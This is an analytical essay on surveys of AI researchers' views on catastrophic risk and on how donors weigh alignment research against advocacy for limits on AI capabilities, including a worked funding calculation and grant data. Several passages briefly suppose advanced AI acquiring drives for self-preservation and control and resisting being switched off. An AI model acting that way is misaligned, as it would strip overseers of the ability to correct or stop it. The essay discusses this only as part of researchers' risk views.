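AI researchers disagree about catastrophic risk partly because they have different ideas of what advanced AI will be, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The paper surveyed 111 people with graduate training or at least a year's professional experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about one in ten replied.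 Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and the participants in a Cambridge AI safety fellowship, which funded the study and supplied most of its safety researchers.

The respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. For six of the statements, the table gives the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating in each group.

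| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry engineers and researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
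| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The 77 per cent in the first row is less impressive beside the 43 per cent in the second. The two figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that others exaggerate those risks.

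Although people in industry were the most likely to call the risks overstated, they were the least likely to call safety work a waste of time. They may value it because it makes products more reliable, a reason that doesn't support slowing AI development.

The comparison between groups depends on very few safety researchers. Field gives their share as 9.3 per cent, which would be eight people out of 86, a total that fits the published shares for all occupations. Probably only seven of them rated the statements, because their averages are all multiples of one seventh. If one of the seven had answered 5 instead of 1, the group's average would have risen by more than half a point. The gap between safety researchers and academics over turning AI off is too large for one person's answer to explain, but the two groups barely differ over wasted time.

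Field found two clusters of answers. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that AGI should come sooner. People in the second see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent. They expected it to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and prioritized safety research and caution. The second view gives people a reason to support both alignment research and capability limits, while the first gives them little reason to support either. The survey therefore mainly shows disagreement about how serious the problem is, and provides little evidence about which remedy should come first.

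Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the safety literature. For example, 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of *instrumental convergence* or knew only its name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Only 15 per cent of those who knew scalable oversight well thought that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, and Field's experiment did not settle whether the reading or the worry comes first. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. The texts ranged from a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell to a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions barely changed after any of them, but one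 short text is a weak test of the effect of years of reading.

Field asked when we should build AGI and offered four answers: never; eventually, but not soon; soon, but not as fast as possible; or as fast as possible. Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", while just over a third of the industry group preferred rapid development. These answers don't show whether respondents would support a rule to delay AGI, because someone can hope it comes late and still expect any such rule to fail.

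### What safety experts told an interviewer

Interviews give people more room to explain their strategy than surveys do. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024), who worked at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He looked for senior people with varied backgrounds and opinions, but also for people he could easily reach.

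One interviewer asked researchers to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented a catastrophe, and to explain how. Eight named technical solutions, seven regulation, six a stronger concern for safety among AI developers, and three slowing AI development. These numbers are minimums, since not every topic came up in every interview. Only one person explicitly opposed slowing down, and two were unenthusiastic about regulation.

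The answers also overlap. Five of the eight who named technical solutions had safety tests in mind, and the most common proposal for regulation was to require such tests before a company releases a model. Researchers have to invent the tests and governments have to enforce them, so people who gave either answer were partly supporting the other.

Another question asked which "research direction (or other activity)" would reduce existential risk the most. Six people chose mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what happens inside a model, though two others spoke against it. Four chose tests of a model's outward behaviour, and four chose governance research or technical work that supports governance. This question comes closest to asking for a ranking, but its wording directs people towards research, because a public campaign or a treaty would have to count as an "other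 activity".

Nine of the experts thought their own field had relied too much on theoretical arguments, eight thought it was too insular, and six thought it had communicated badly. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad, even though their founders were concerned about safety.

The interviewees' criticisms conflicted on whether alignment research or limits on AI capabilities should come first. Three considered campaigning for a pause a mistake, and one supported a pause. Three thought the field had long underestimated public outreach and policy. One interviewee, Holly Elmore, suspected that her colleagues wanted the solution to be technical because they found technical work interesting and fun.

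Nobody from MIRI took part, as none of the staff McLean approached was available. Several interviewees criticised MIRI, which had no representative to respond. Its turn to policy became public in January 2024, as the interviews were ending. The three votes for slowing AI may therefore understate how common that view was among safety experts.

*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, August 2026) draws on newer interviews with 25 AI researchers about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Field wrote that researchers at the top AI companies worry more about automating their own job than any other. The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also addresses the danger of automating AI research, and IFP proposes a threshold for it.

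### Surveys from 2016 to 2023

By 2019, well before ChatGPT, most machine-learning researchers wanted more safety research. In a 2016 survey with 352 respondents, 47 per cent thought AI safety should have more priority. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the question in September and October 2019, and the share was 68 per cent. They contacted 3,030 researchers who had papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 completed at least part of the survey. A lottery for $250 gift cards gave people with no interest in AI safety some reason to reply.

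Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the definition of safety research may account for some of the rise. The 2016 survey defined it as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. The 2019 definition covered making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Any company would want such systems for commercial reasons, so research under the 2019 definition is easier to support.

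*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of AI safety and governance specialists that covered both alignment research and limits on AI capabilities. The survey was sent to 92 experts and received 51 replies between 26 April and 8 May 2023, soon after that year's pause letter. About half of the respondents worked at AI companies, and most of the rest at universities, think tanks and nonprofits. They rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, 85 per cent of respondents agreed with a given statement.

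The following five statements bear most directly on the choice between safety research and limits.

| What companies should do | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Have a significant fraction of employees work on safety and alignment rather than capabilities | 1.7 |
| Pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
| Increase the compute for their largest training runs only gradually | 1.2 |
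| Register large training runs with a government body | 1.1 |
| Not release models much more capable than any existing ones | 0.6 |

The experts supported a conditional commitment to pause almost as strongly as they supported adding safety staff. They were less supportive of limits that would apply at all times, such as increasing compute only gradually. This fits the position that limits should wait for a warning sign, though the survey had no questions about a worldwide halt or an immediate pause. People at AI companies rated the conditional pause 1.4 on average and everyone else rated it 1.9, but the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

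Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording made agreement easier. A "significant fraction" of employees could mean a tenth or a half. The statement on pausing doesn't specify which capabilities are dangerous enough, who decides, or how long the pause lasts, so two people could strongly agree with it and still disagree about actual cases.

### Questions about the pace of AI

Machine-learning researchers agree more about the need for safety research than about how fast AI should progress. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), they disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but broadly agreed that research on reducing the risks deserved more priority. These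 results are useful for building a coalition, but they don't show whether alignment research or slower development would reduce the risk more.

AI Impacts has since published a 2024 edition of the survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The project describes its surveys as asking when AI will match human abilities, how fast it will improve, and whether it will help or harm people. The question about speed asks for a forecast, and someone who expects rapid progress may be dismayed by that prospect.

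Preferences about speed are also sensitive to wording. Tech Brew (2025) reported in April on a survey in which four in ten respondents said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, 29 per cent said that it should, and the rest took neither side. Someone can oppose developing AI as quickly as possible and still be content with the current speed, so this is weaker evidence of support for limits than it may seem.

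A group at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports the group's conclusion that existential risk was not the researchers' main worry. This is compatible with AI Impacts' 2023 finding that the median researcher put at least a 5 per cent chance on extinction or something similar, because a person can believe that and still worry more about something far more likely, such as disinformation. An open question about people's greatest worry shows what comes to mind first, and it can miss a danger they consider unlikely but terrible.

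The most recent figures come from an online survey of 103 AI researchers by Cybernews, a technology publication, from 1 to 9 October 2026. Nearly 40 per cent wanted the most advanced AI slowed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI, apparently in the same survey. If both reports describe the same survey, more than a tenth wanted it stopped.

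The supporters of a slowdown must include some people who did not expect a bad outcome, because only 29 per cent of the respondents expected AI to have a bad effect on humanity in the long run. Nearly half expected a good one. About 64 per cent thought it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The sample was only 103 people, so even if Cybernews had picked them at random, the true share in favour of slowing AI could easily be ten points higher or lower. The questions asked in 2025 and 2026 also differ too much to show whether support for slowing AI has grown.

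### Why agreement on both does not settle the order

In these questions, researchers are asked to rate one thing at a time, to forecast, or to describe what they would like to happen, but not to rank alignment research against limits on AI capabilities.

Two researchers could give identical answers to the survey by Schuett and colleagues and still disagree about whether alignment research or limits on capabilities should come first. Both might strongly agree that AI companies need more safety staff and should pause if they find dangerous capabilities. But one might think that governments will never enforce a pause, and so would spend the next million dollars on alignment research. The other might think that alignment research can't finish in time, and so would spend the money on a campaign for a treaty.

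Respondents can also agree with every statement without choosing between them. When Zhang and colleagues asked how important it was to manage various problems with AI, from mass surveillance to hiring bias, almost all the problems scored about 2.5 out of 3. People usually rate everything as important when they are allowed to. The small gap between the scores for safety staff (1.7) and a conditional pause (1.6) doesn't show which one respondents would put first, because a statement can score higher if its wording is vaguer or if companies already do what it recommends.

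A better survey would ask people to divide a fixed budget between alignment research and work on limiting AI capabilities, with separate questions about the field as a whole and the respondent's own career. It would also ask how likely they think an enforceable limit is and how much they expect another year of alignment research to achieve. Without those answers, nobody could tell whether two people who divided the budget differently disagreed about politics or about the technical problem.

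### How recruitment affects the results

Schuett and colleagues admit that their list of experts was probably biased towards people they knew. Field notes that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer his survey, and his table shows how much the mix of respondents affects the results. Respondents gave an average rating of 3.13 to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, which indicates slight agreement. If half had been safety researchers and half academics, the average would have been about 2.4, and respondents would have appeared to disagree on average.

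*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard University event on AI risk with the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Before the event, the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was around 50 per cent, while the researchers' median was 5 per cent. The audience answered a slightly different question, chose from ranges instead of giving a number, and did so more than two years later, after much progress in AI. But AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports medians of 5 or 10 per cent for four versions of its own question, so wording alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. People who attend an event about AI risk are also probably more worried about it to begin with.

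The way a survey recruits respondents can also distort its findings about which remedy they prefer. People tend to work on the remedy they expect to succeed, whether that is technical alignment research or political campaigning and policy. A survey that recruited through a technical fellowship would probably find more support for alignment research than one that recruited through a campaign's mailing list, even if both groups were equally afraid of AI.

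Surveys that recruit researchers from conference papers don't rely on the AI safety field's own networks, but they include many people who have never studied the problem. In Field's survey, 58 per cent of respondents had at most heard of scalable oversight, on which the AI companies' alignment plans partly rely. The relevant expertise is also split between fields. Alignment researchers are well placed to judge whether their work can finish in time, but they have no special knowledge of whether the United States and China would keep an agreement. Diplomats who understand treaties may know little about alignment.

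## How a donor can compare the two: a worked calculation

A donor can give the next dollar to either alignment research or limits on AI capabilities, while a survey respondent can support both. Some donors have published their reasoning and the numbers they guessed, so readers can change the numbers and see which changes affect which option ranks first.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

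Effective altruists usually compare causes by three criteria. *Scale* is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem, *neglectedness* is how few resources already go into it, and *tractability* is how much of it extra resources would solve. Together they give the value of the *marginal dollar*, the next dollar given as distinct from the average dollar already spent. A common way to write this is as a product:

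(good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The calculation uses three terms, which are scale, tractability and neglectedness. Suppose, with invented figures, that alignment research receives $1 billion and advocacy for limits receives $50 million. Another $1 million would increase the research budget by 0.1 per cent and the advocacy budget by 2 per cent, so advocacy is 20 times as neglected. The $1 million therefore does more good in advocacy, unless a 1 per cent increase in research funding achieves at least 20 times as much as a 1 per cent increase in advocacy funding.

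Donors who accept all this still disagree, though least about scale, because both kinds of work aim to prevent the same catastrophe. Some, however, think a pause would also give society time to deal with other dangers, such as misuse.

Neglectedness depends on what a donor counts. A donor who includes the safety budgets of AI companies will think alignment research is well funded, unless they regard much of that work as public relations. A cause can also be neglected for a good reason, if other donors looked at it and judged it hopeless. Limits on AI capabilities also face opposition from paid lobbyists, which alignment research does not.

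Tractability is the hardest to estimate. In *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, respondents valued a 5 per cent improvement in US AI policy about as much as another $8.1 million for a good grant-maker, or 13 more technical AI academics. A critic who admitted to being biased thought this far too low, because the US government can bind all the leading companies and has a $6 trillion budget. Much depends on whether "5 per cent" means, for example, a slightly better reporting rule or a twentieth of the way to an enforceable halt.

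### A donation as a vote

In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, Michael Dickens (2024) worked through this choice for his own donations. He studied computer science and claims no expertise in AI. He did not expect researchers to solve alignment in time. His best hopes were that advanced AI would be harder to build than it looks or that alignment would turn out to be easy, and his money could not make either more likely. But policy had surprised him, because California's legislature had just passed a safety bill, SB 1047, though the governor vetoed it. Dickens was about 80 per cent confident that policy was the more promising approach.

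He then built a rough model in which giving works like voting. One vote changes an election only if the other votes are tied, and one dollar for alignment research changes the outcome only if total spending ends up very close to what alignment costs. If alignment is easy, there will be enough money without him, and if it is very hard, there will be far too little even with his dollar, so it matters only if the difficulty falls in a narrow range between the two.

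His median guess was that solving alignment would cost about $100 billion and that the world would spend about $1 billion. If he had been confident in both figures, the chance of a tie would have been almost zero. But he thought either could be wrong by a large factor, so the ranges of plausible cost and spending overlapped.

With these inputs, Dickens found that a donation to policy was about 3 times as cost-effective as one to research. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raised the ratio above 1,000. The ratio fell below 1, making research the better donation, if the chance of solving alignment without government action was close to 50%.

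Dickens wrote that he had chosen policy before he built the model. If the model had disagreed with him, he would have changed the model, and changed his mind only if no reasonable version fitted his beliefs. The threefold advantage is therefore a check that his beliefs are consistent, and adds little evidence that they are true. It also applies to policy in general, including reporting duties and safety tests. He argues separately for a pause over milder rules.

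### A simplified version

The following calculation is an illustration of the voting idea and not a reconstruction of Dickens's model. Assume that the world will spend $1 billion on alignment research and that success depends only on whether this covers the cost. Let

D = log₁₀(cost / spending)

If D is 2, alignment costs 100 times what the world spends. If D is 0, spending matches the cost, which corresponds to a tied election. We assume D follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 2. Its standard deviation measures how unsure the donor is. A standard deviation of 1 means the donor is about two-thirds sure that the cost is within a factor of ten of $100 billion.

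The chance of success is the share of the area under the curve that lies to the left of zero. The value of an extra dollar depends on the curve's height at zero, called the density, because that is where a little more money turns failure into success. Dividing the density by spending and by 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) gives the extra chance of success per dollar.

| Standard deviation | Middle two-thirds of possible costs | Density at zero | Chance that $1 billion is enough | Chance that another $1 million makes the difference |
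|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $32 billion to $316 billion | 0.0003 | 0.003% | 1 in 8.6 million |
| 1 | $10 billion to $1 trillion | 0.054 | 2% | 1 in 43,000 |
| 2 | $1 billion to $10 trillion | 0.12 | 16% | 1 in 19,000 |

The median cost is $100 billion in every row, but a dollar is worth about 450 times as much in the last row as in the first. Two donors could agree that alignment will probably cost 100 times what the world spends and still reach opposite conclusions, because one is more certain of that estimate. Nobody has measured the right standard deviation, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Oddly, the method also makes research look more valuable to a donor who knows less about it.

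The same applies to policy. Dickens argued in 2025 that people know enough about alignment to be fairly sure it is far from solved, but that it is less clear what it would take to get good regulation. If success in politics also depends on crossing a threshold, being less sure where that threshold lies raises the value of a dollar that would otherwise seem very unlikely to make a difference.

Now suppose total research spending rises to $10 billion. With a standard deviation of 1, the chance of success rises from 2 to 16 percent. A near tie becomes about four and a half times as likely, but each dollar is a tenth as large relative to the total, so the value of the marginal dollar falls by more than half. Large donors might therefore achieve a lot by funding research while making it a worse choice for later donors.

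With a standard deviation of 0.5, the tenfold increase instead makes the marginal dollar worth about 40 times as much as before, because spending is now closer to the likely cost. The chance of success is still only 2 per cent. A neglected cause can therefore be a poor choice for a small donor if nobody else will bring its funding close to the likely cost.

Moving to even odds also has a large effect. With a standard deviation of 1, lowering the mean from 2 to 0 makes the marginal research dollar about seven times as valuable. That would be more than enough to reverse a threefold advantage for policy, in line with what Dickens found.

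The simplified version does not reproduce all his results. His default inputs gave a one-in-four chance that alignment would cost less than $1 billion and the same chance that it would cost more than $1 trillion. (These figures imply a median of about $32 billion, lower than the $100 billion he states.) When he raised the lower figure to $10 billion, the value of research spending dropped to about zero, but in the simplified version it drops by only about a quarter. Some other assumption in his model must make it much more sensitive to this change, and a donor would need to identify that assumption before relying on the 3 or the 1,000.

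### Problems with the method

Alignment may not have a price, because money cannot quickly produce experienced researchers. Spending $100 billion in two years would probably achieve less than spending it over twenty. *How hard a problem is alignment* uses the Apollo programme, which cost about $200 billion in today's money, as one yardstick, but treats the real difficulty as unknown. It offers a guess that the work is 10 to 20 per cent done. Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, also compares alignment to Apollo. He argues that AI safety lacks Apollo's institutional rigour, which money alone would not supply, and gets about a hundredth of the investment that goes into capabilities.

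Research may also reduce the risk without solving the whole problem. McAleese, for instance, assumed that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by a fixed amount. If every $1 billion lowered it by one percentage point, another $1 million would lower it by 1 in 100,000, however much other people gave. A donor who accepts this assumption doesn't need to estimate how close spending is to a threshold, so the comparison with voting would be misleading.

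The estimates for policy are even less certain. A campaign for limits has to get a law passed, the law has to be strong enough, governments have to enforce it, and researchers have to use the extra time well. If a donor overestimates each of these four chances by a factor of two, the estimate for the whole chain is 16 times too high. Evidence from other fields helps only a little. *Lobbying and Policy Change*, a 2009 book that Dickens cites, found that most factors did not predict whether a campaign would win. One of the best predictors was how many of the campaign's lobbyists had previously worked in government.

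Dickens acknowledges this uncertainty in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025). He wants a global ban on superintelligence until somebody proves it safe, but he does not expect one. He puts the chance of catastrophe at around 50 per cent and sees no plan that looks feasible. He calls advocacy for a pause the least bad plan, mainly because he thinks the others are worse than people suppose. He says he has no strong argument for this ranking and that it "just seems true" to him.

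The simplest comparison leaves out the harm that policy work can do. With a standard deviation of 1, a $100 million gift to research raises the chance of success by about 0.23 percentage points. Suppose a campaign costing the same has a 1 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. If we ignore harm, the campaign looks more than four times as good. But if it also has a 0.8 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, its net gain is 0.2 points and research is slightly better. If that risk were 0.4 per cent, the net gain would be 0.6 points and the campaign would be better, but no donor can estimate the risk precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

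Scott Alexander described one way this could happen in a comment on Dickens's 2024 post. He thought the outcome might depend on how much effort AI companies put into alignment once AI is rapidly speeding up its own development. He imagined OpenAI executives deciding whether to assign 10 or 20 per cent of their AI systems to alignment. If the industry had come to hate safety advocates as enemies by then, the executives might choose the lower figure, and five bills like SB 1047 might not make up for that. Alexander leaned towards activism that achieves the most for the goodwill it uses up. He also leaned towards preparing a pause campaign for later, when the danger would be more obvious and a pause could free AI systems for safety research.

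Dickens replied that this relied on several strong assumptions, including that alignment is fairly easy and that company leaders are open to persuasion. But he said Alexander had made him less certain about the value of working inside the system. Mikhail Samin, whose fund for testing messages about AI risk was Dickens's first choice, also objected. He wrote that PauseAI US, which organises protests and lobbies for a pause, was likely to do more harm than good. Dickens had ranked PauseAI US second and planned to give it $30,000 of his $40,000.

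Dickens later reviewed the best studies he could find on protests and concluded that peaceful ones increase public support. Some compare places where it rained on the day of a protest with places where it stayed dry, which helps separate the effect of the protest from existing local opinion. The studies covered nationwide movements, however, and he found no good evidence about small protests like those against AI.

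Finally, the two kinds of work may be complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. In the simplified version, suppose that a limit doubles the time before dangerous AI arrives and that research spending continues at the same yearly rate. Total spending doubles from $1 billion to $2 billion, and the chance of success rises from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent. If research already had ten times the money, the same delay would raise the chance from 16 to 24 per cent, a gain nearly four times as large. How a donor should rank research and limits therefore depends on what other donors fund. *How hard a problem is alignment* recommends more than doubling the field's growth rate and also buying time if possible.

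### Dickens's review of the field

If the marginal values of research and policy are this uncertain, donors may rely more on neglectedness, which they can at least try to measure. In September 2025 Dickens published a review of the field, commissioned by the research group Rethink Priorities. He spent three months on it and covered 34 areas and 77 organisations, although he soon narrowed his search to advocacy on existential risk and to making advanced AI good for animals.

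He distinguished policy research, which works out what rules would be good, from advocacy, which tries to get them adopted. He thought research was much better funded, and cited an estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that there were three times as many AI governance researchers as advocates. Rethink Priorities wrote in the executive summary that implementation work, such as drafting laws and briefing politicians, gets less than 10 per cent as much funding as technical and policy safety research combined.

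That figure comes from "quick estimates", and Dickens says he made no serious attempt to measure the split. If it is even roughly right, it shows a large imbalance, but it is too rough to put into a formula. Changing it from 3 to 9 per cent would change the neglectedness term threefold, as much as the whole advantage he had calculated for policy the year before.

Dickens's two top ideas for reducing existential risk were to talk to policymakers and to write draft laws. He argued that politicians may be willing to sponsor a bill but have no time to write one, and that law firms can be paid to do much of the drafting. Both ideas can produce results within a few years, which matters to him because he gave a 25 to 75 per cent chance of transformative AI within five years and thought most safety work needed two decades or more. The same ideas could produce weak rules as easily as strong ones.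 He accepted this because his brief look at other industries suggested that weak regulation leads to stronger regulation more often than not, although he also found counterexamples.

A donor who chooses a neglected cause also risks funding a group that soon closes. In 2024 Dickens ranked the Center for AI Policy, which wanted the US government to be able to shut down dangerous AI, third among his options. It was well short of its $1.6 million budget for 2025, and by the time of his review it was mostly defunct. A donation to a group that is short of money can be an excellent choice if it keeps the group going, but it may only postpone the group's closure.

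### Advice to new donors in 2026

In 2026 the discussion turned to much larger donors, especially the OpenAI Foundation and the founders and employees of Anthropic. Sophie Kim, an AI policy researcher who writes the blog The Counterfactual, argued that they should spend billions on mass media, campaigning and lobbying. She reasoned that the AI safety field, with only a few thousand people, could not quickly spend that much on research, whereas film studios, advertisers and election campaigns could. She added that without legislation, companies can ignore whatever researchers discover.

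Kim's strongest evidence is about neglectedness. By her count, the AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the largest safety lobbying group spent $310,000. She adds that Americans tell pollsters they support AI rules but rank AI near the bottom of the issues they care about, so there is support for a campaign to mobilise. Her evidence on tractability is weaker. She cites a documentary about AI risk that had an Oscar-winning director and good reviews but sold only about 64,000 cinema tickets. She blames its distribution, and she may be right, but the case also shows that spending can fail to attract much attention. Kim also has an interest in the question, because she is helping to set up a service that advises donors on neglected areas of AI safety.

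She has also advised smaller donors to move money from research charities to lobbying groups. In the United States, a gift to a charity is usually tax-deductible, but the charity can do only limited lobbying. A gift to a "501(c)(4)" advocacy group is not deductible, but the group can lobby freely. Kim suggests reducing the gift so that it costs the donor the same after tax. If a donor saves 35 per cent in tax, for example, a $100,000 gift to a charity costs as much as a $65,000 gift to a lobbying group. The lobbying group then has to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice, and a threefold advantage per dollar would shrink to about twofold. Some donors can't easily make this switch. Dickens, for example, keeps most of his donation money in an account that can fund only charities.

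Some of the new money has gone directly into elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Public First's main opponent, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million that year. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises Public First's political arm for keeping its operations opaque, so donors who want to follow Anthropic's example will find the results hard to judge.

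Employees have also given directly to candidates. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports $186,000 from Anthropic employees for Alex Bores and more than $110,000 for Scott Wiener. The law caps each person's donation to a candidate, so many donors can matter more than one rich donor. But both candidates are best known for state laws that promote transparency, which Dickens called a step in the right direction but far too weak to prevent extinction. Donations to Bores and Wiener therefore support limits on AI capabilities only if the two go on to propose stronger rules.

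New donors who lack the time to choose can delegate. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and created funds that outsiders can join, aimed at people who give over $250,000 a year. Delegating gives donors access to professional research, but if they all rely on the same grant-maker, they will all share its mistake if it misjudges how hard alignment is. Donors who earned their money at an AI company may also find it easier to believe in alignment research than in a halt that would make their remaining shares less valuable.

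Donors have reasons to give before the larger sums arrive. New organisations need time to hire and to earn politicians' trust, and large funders can later expand the ones that work. But in the simplified version only the final total counts, so giving early does not avoid diminishing returns. With a standard deviation of 1, a donor who expects others to multiply research spending by ten should already value a research dollar at less than half as much, and look harder at whatever the new donors are unlikely to fund. For a donor who is more certain of the $100 billion, the same expectation makes giving to research far more attractive.

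## Where funders have put their money

A donor looking for neglected work has to know what other funders already pay for. Grant records are the best public evidence, but funders decide what to publish and how to group it, and the largest funder does not publish the most relevant figure.

### Coefficient Giving's totals

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest grant-maker in AI safety. It reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, having committed $352 million in August alone. For comparison, Campos and Schiff put all its grants for reducing AI risk up to 2023 at $330 million in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*.

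Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to date is $160 million to Resolution, Irving's new organisation, for alignment research. It also approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Another $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved that grant 12 days after first discussing it.

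These are multi-year commitments, so grantees will spend less than the full amounts in a single year. Redwood's grant comes to about $35 million a year and Epoch's to about $23 million.

Coefficient Giving cites two main reasons for the increase. Its staff now think transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and they want organisations to be ready for much more money from new donors. Supporters of a halt also cite such short timelines, but as a reason to give up on alignment research.

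The $351 million doesn't show how Coefficient Giving divides its money between alignment research and limits on AI capabilities, because it excludes AI policy grants, which a separate team makes. The announcement names a new head of policy work in Washington, Caleb Watney, but gives no policy budget. Some of the $351 million could also support either approach. For example, a training programme may produce an interpretability researcher or someone who later drafts a treaty.

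An outside digest of AI safety funders gives a higher figure for 2025, about $400 million. This is the sum of the 226 public grants from two Coefficient Giving funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks in general. The total can be higher because these funds also pay for policy work. But policy spending could be well above or below the $49 million difference, because the digest leaves out unpublished grants, whose size its author does not know, and the more general fund may include grants that have little to do with AI.

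Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which had a January 2026 deadline, offered typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. The largest of these would total $4 million, a fortieth of Resolution's grant. Coefficient Giving has since paused the call, partly so that staff can look for projects themselves, which may be larger.

A big research grant also doesn't prove that the funder ranks research above limits. Alignment researchers need chips and high salaries, and Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget more for both. A small office that drafts laws could not sensibly spend $160 million, however highly a funder valued it. The grant to Resolution doesn't count against limits either, since Irving himself thinks AI development should already have slowed down.

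### Jaan Tallinn's priorities

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has published a list of what he wants his philanthropy to achieve. The restrictive half consists of certification of data centres, speed limits, liability laws, labelling requirements, committees with a veto, and off-switches. The constructive half includes AI that assists human intelligence, AI for healthcare, safety specifications, and controls built into hardware.

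Tallinn gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but does not choose its grants one by one. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve evaluators estimated how much good each applicant would do with additional money, and Tallinn decided how far to defer to each evaluator. Software turned these judgements into recommended grants, which he could then adjust. The results therefore reflect the evaluators' priorities as well as his.

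The 2025 round's 88 recommended grants totalled $34.3 million. The table lists each grant in full under the recipient organisation's main kind of work. Tests of dangerous AI behaviour count as technical research. Journalism and whistleblower support count as policy and public communication. The last row includes organisations whose main work is unclear.

| Main kind of work, 2025 round | Grants | Amount | Share |
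|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy, law and public communication | 32 | $17.3 million | 50% |
| Technical AI research and testing | 24 | $7.2 million | 21% |
| Training, community and forecasting | 13 | $4.5 million | 13% |
| Biosecurity, longevity, other causes and unclear cases | 19 | $5.3 million | 15% |

The first three rows add up to about $29 million. Another analyst, who checked the organisations' websites and sorted the grants by cause, reached a similar estimate for AI. The divisions within AI are less certain. Palisade Research, for instance, demonstrates dangerous behaviour by AI systems partly to inform policymakers. Moving its $1.1 million from technical research to policy would change both shares by about three percentage points.

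Half the money went to policy and communication, but much less went to groups that clearly seek limits on AI capabilities. MIRI, which wants a halt, was recommended for $1.6 million, or 5 per cent of the total. The share rises to 11 per cent if the AI Futures Project's $2.0 million is included, although that group did not publish its pacing proposals until 2026. Many of the other policy groups might support a limit, but they also work on reporting rules, standards and research.

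Most of MIRI's recommendation, nearly $1.4 million, was also a matching pledge, which the fund pays only if other donors give too. Such pledges made up more than a quarter of the round's money.

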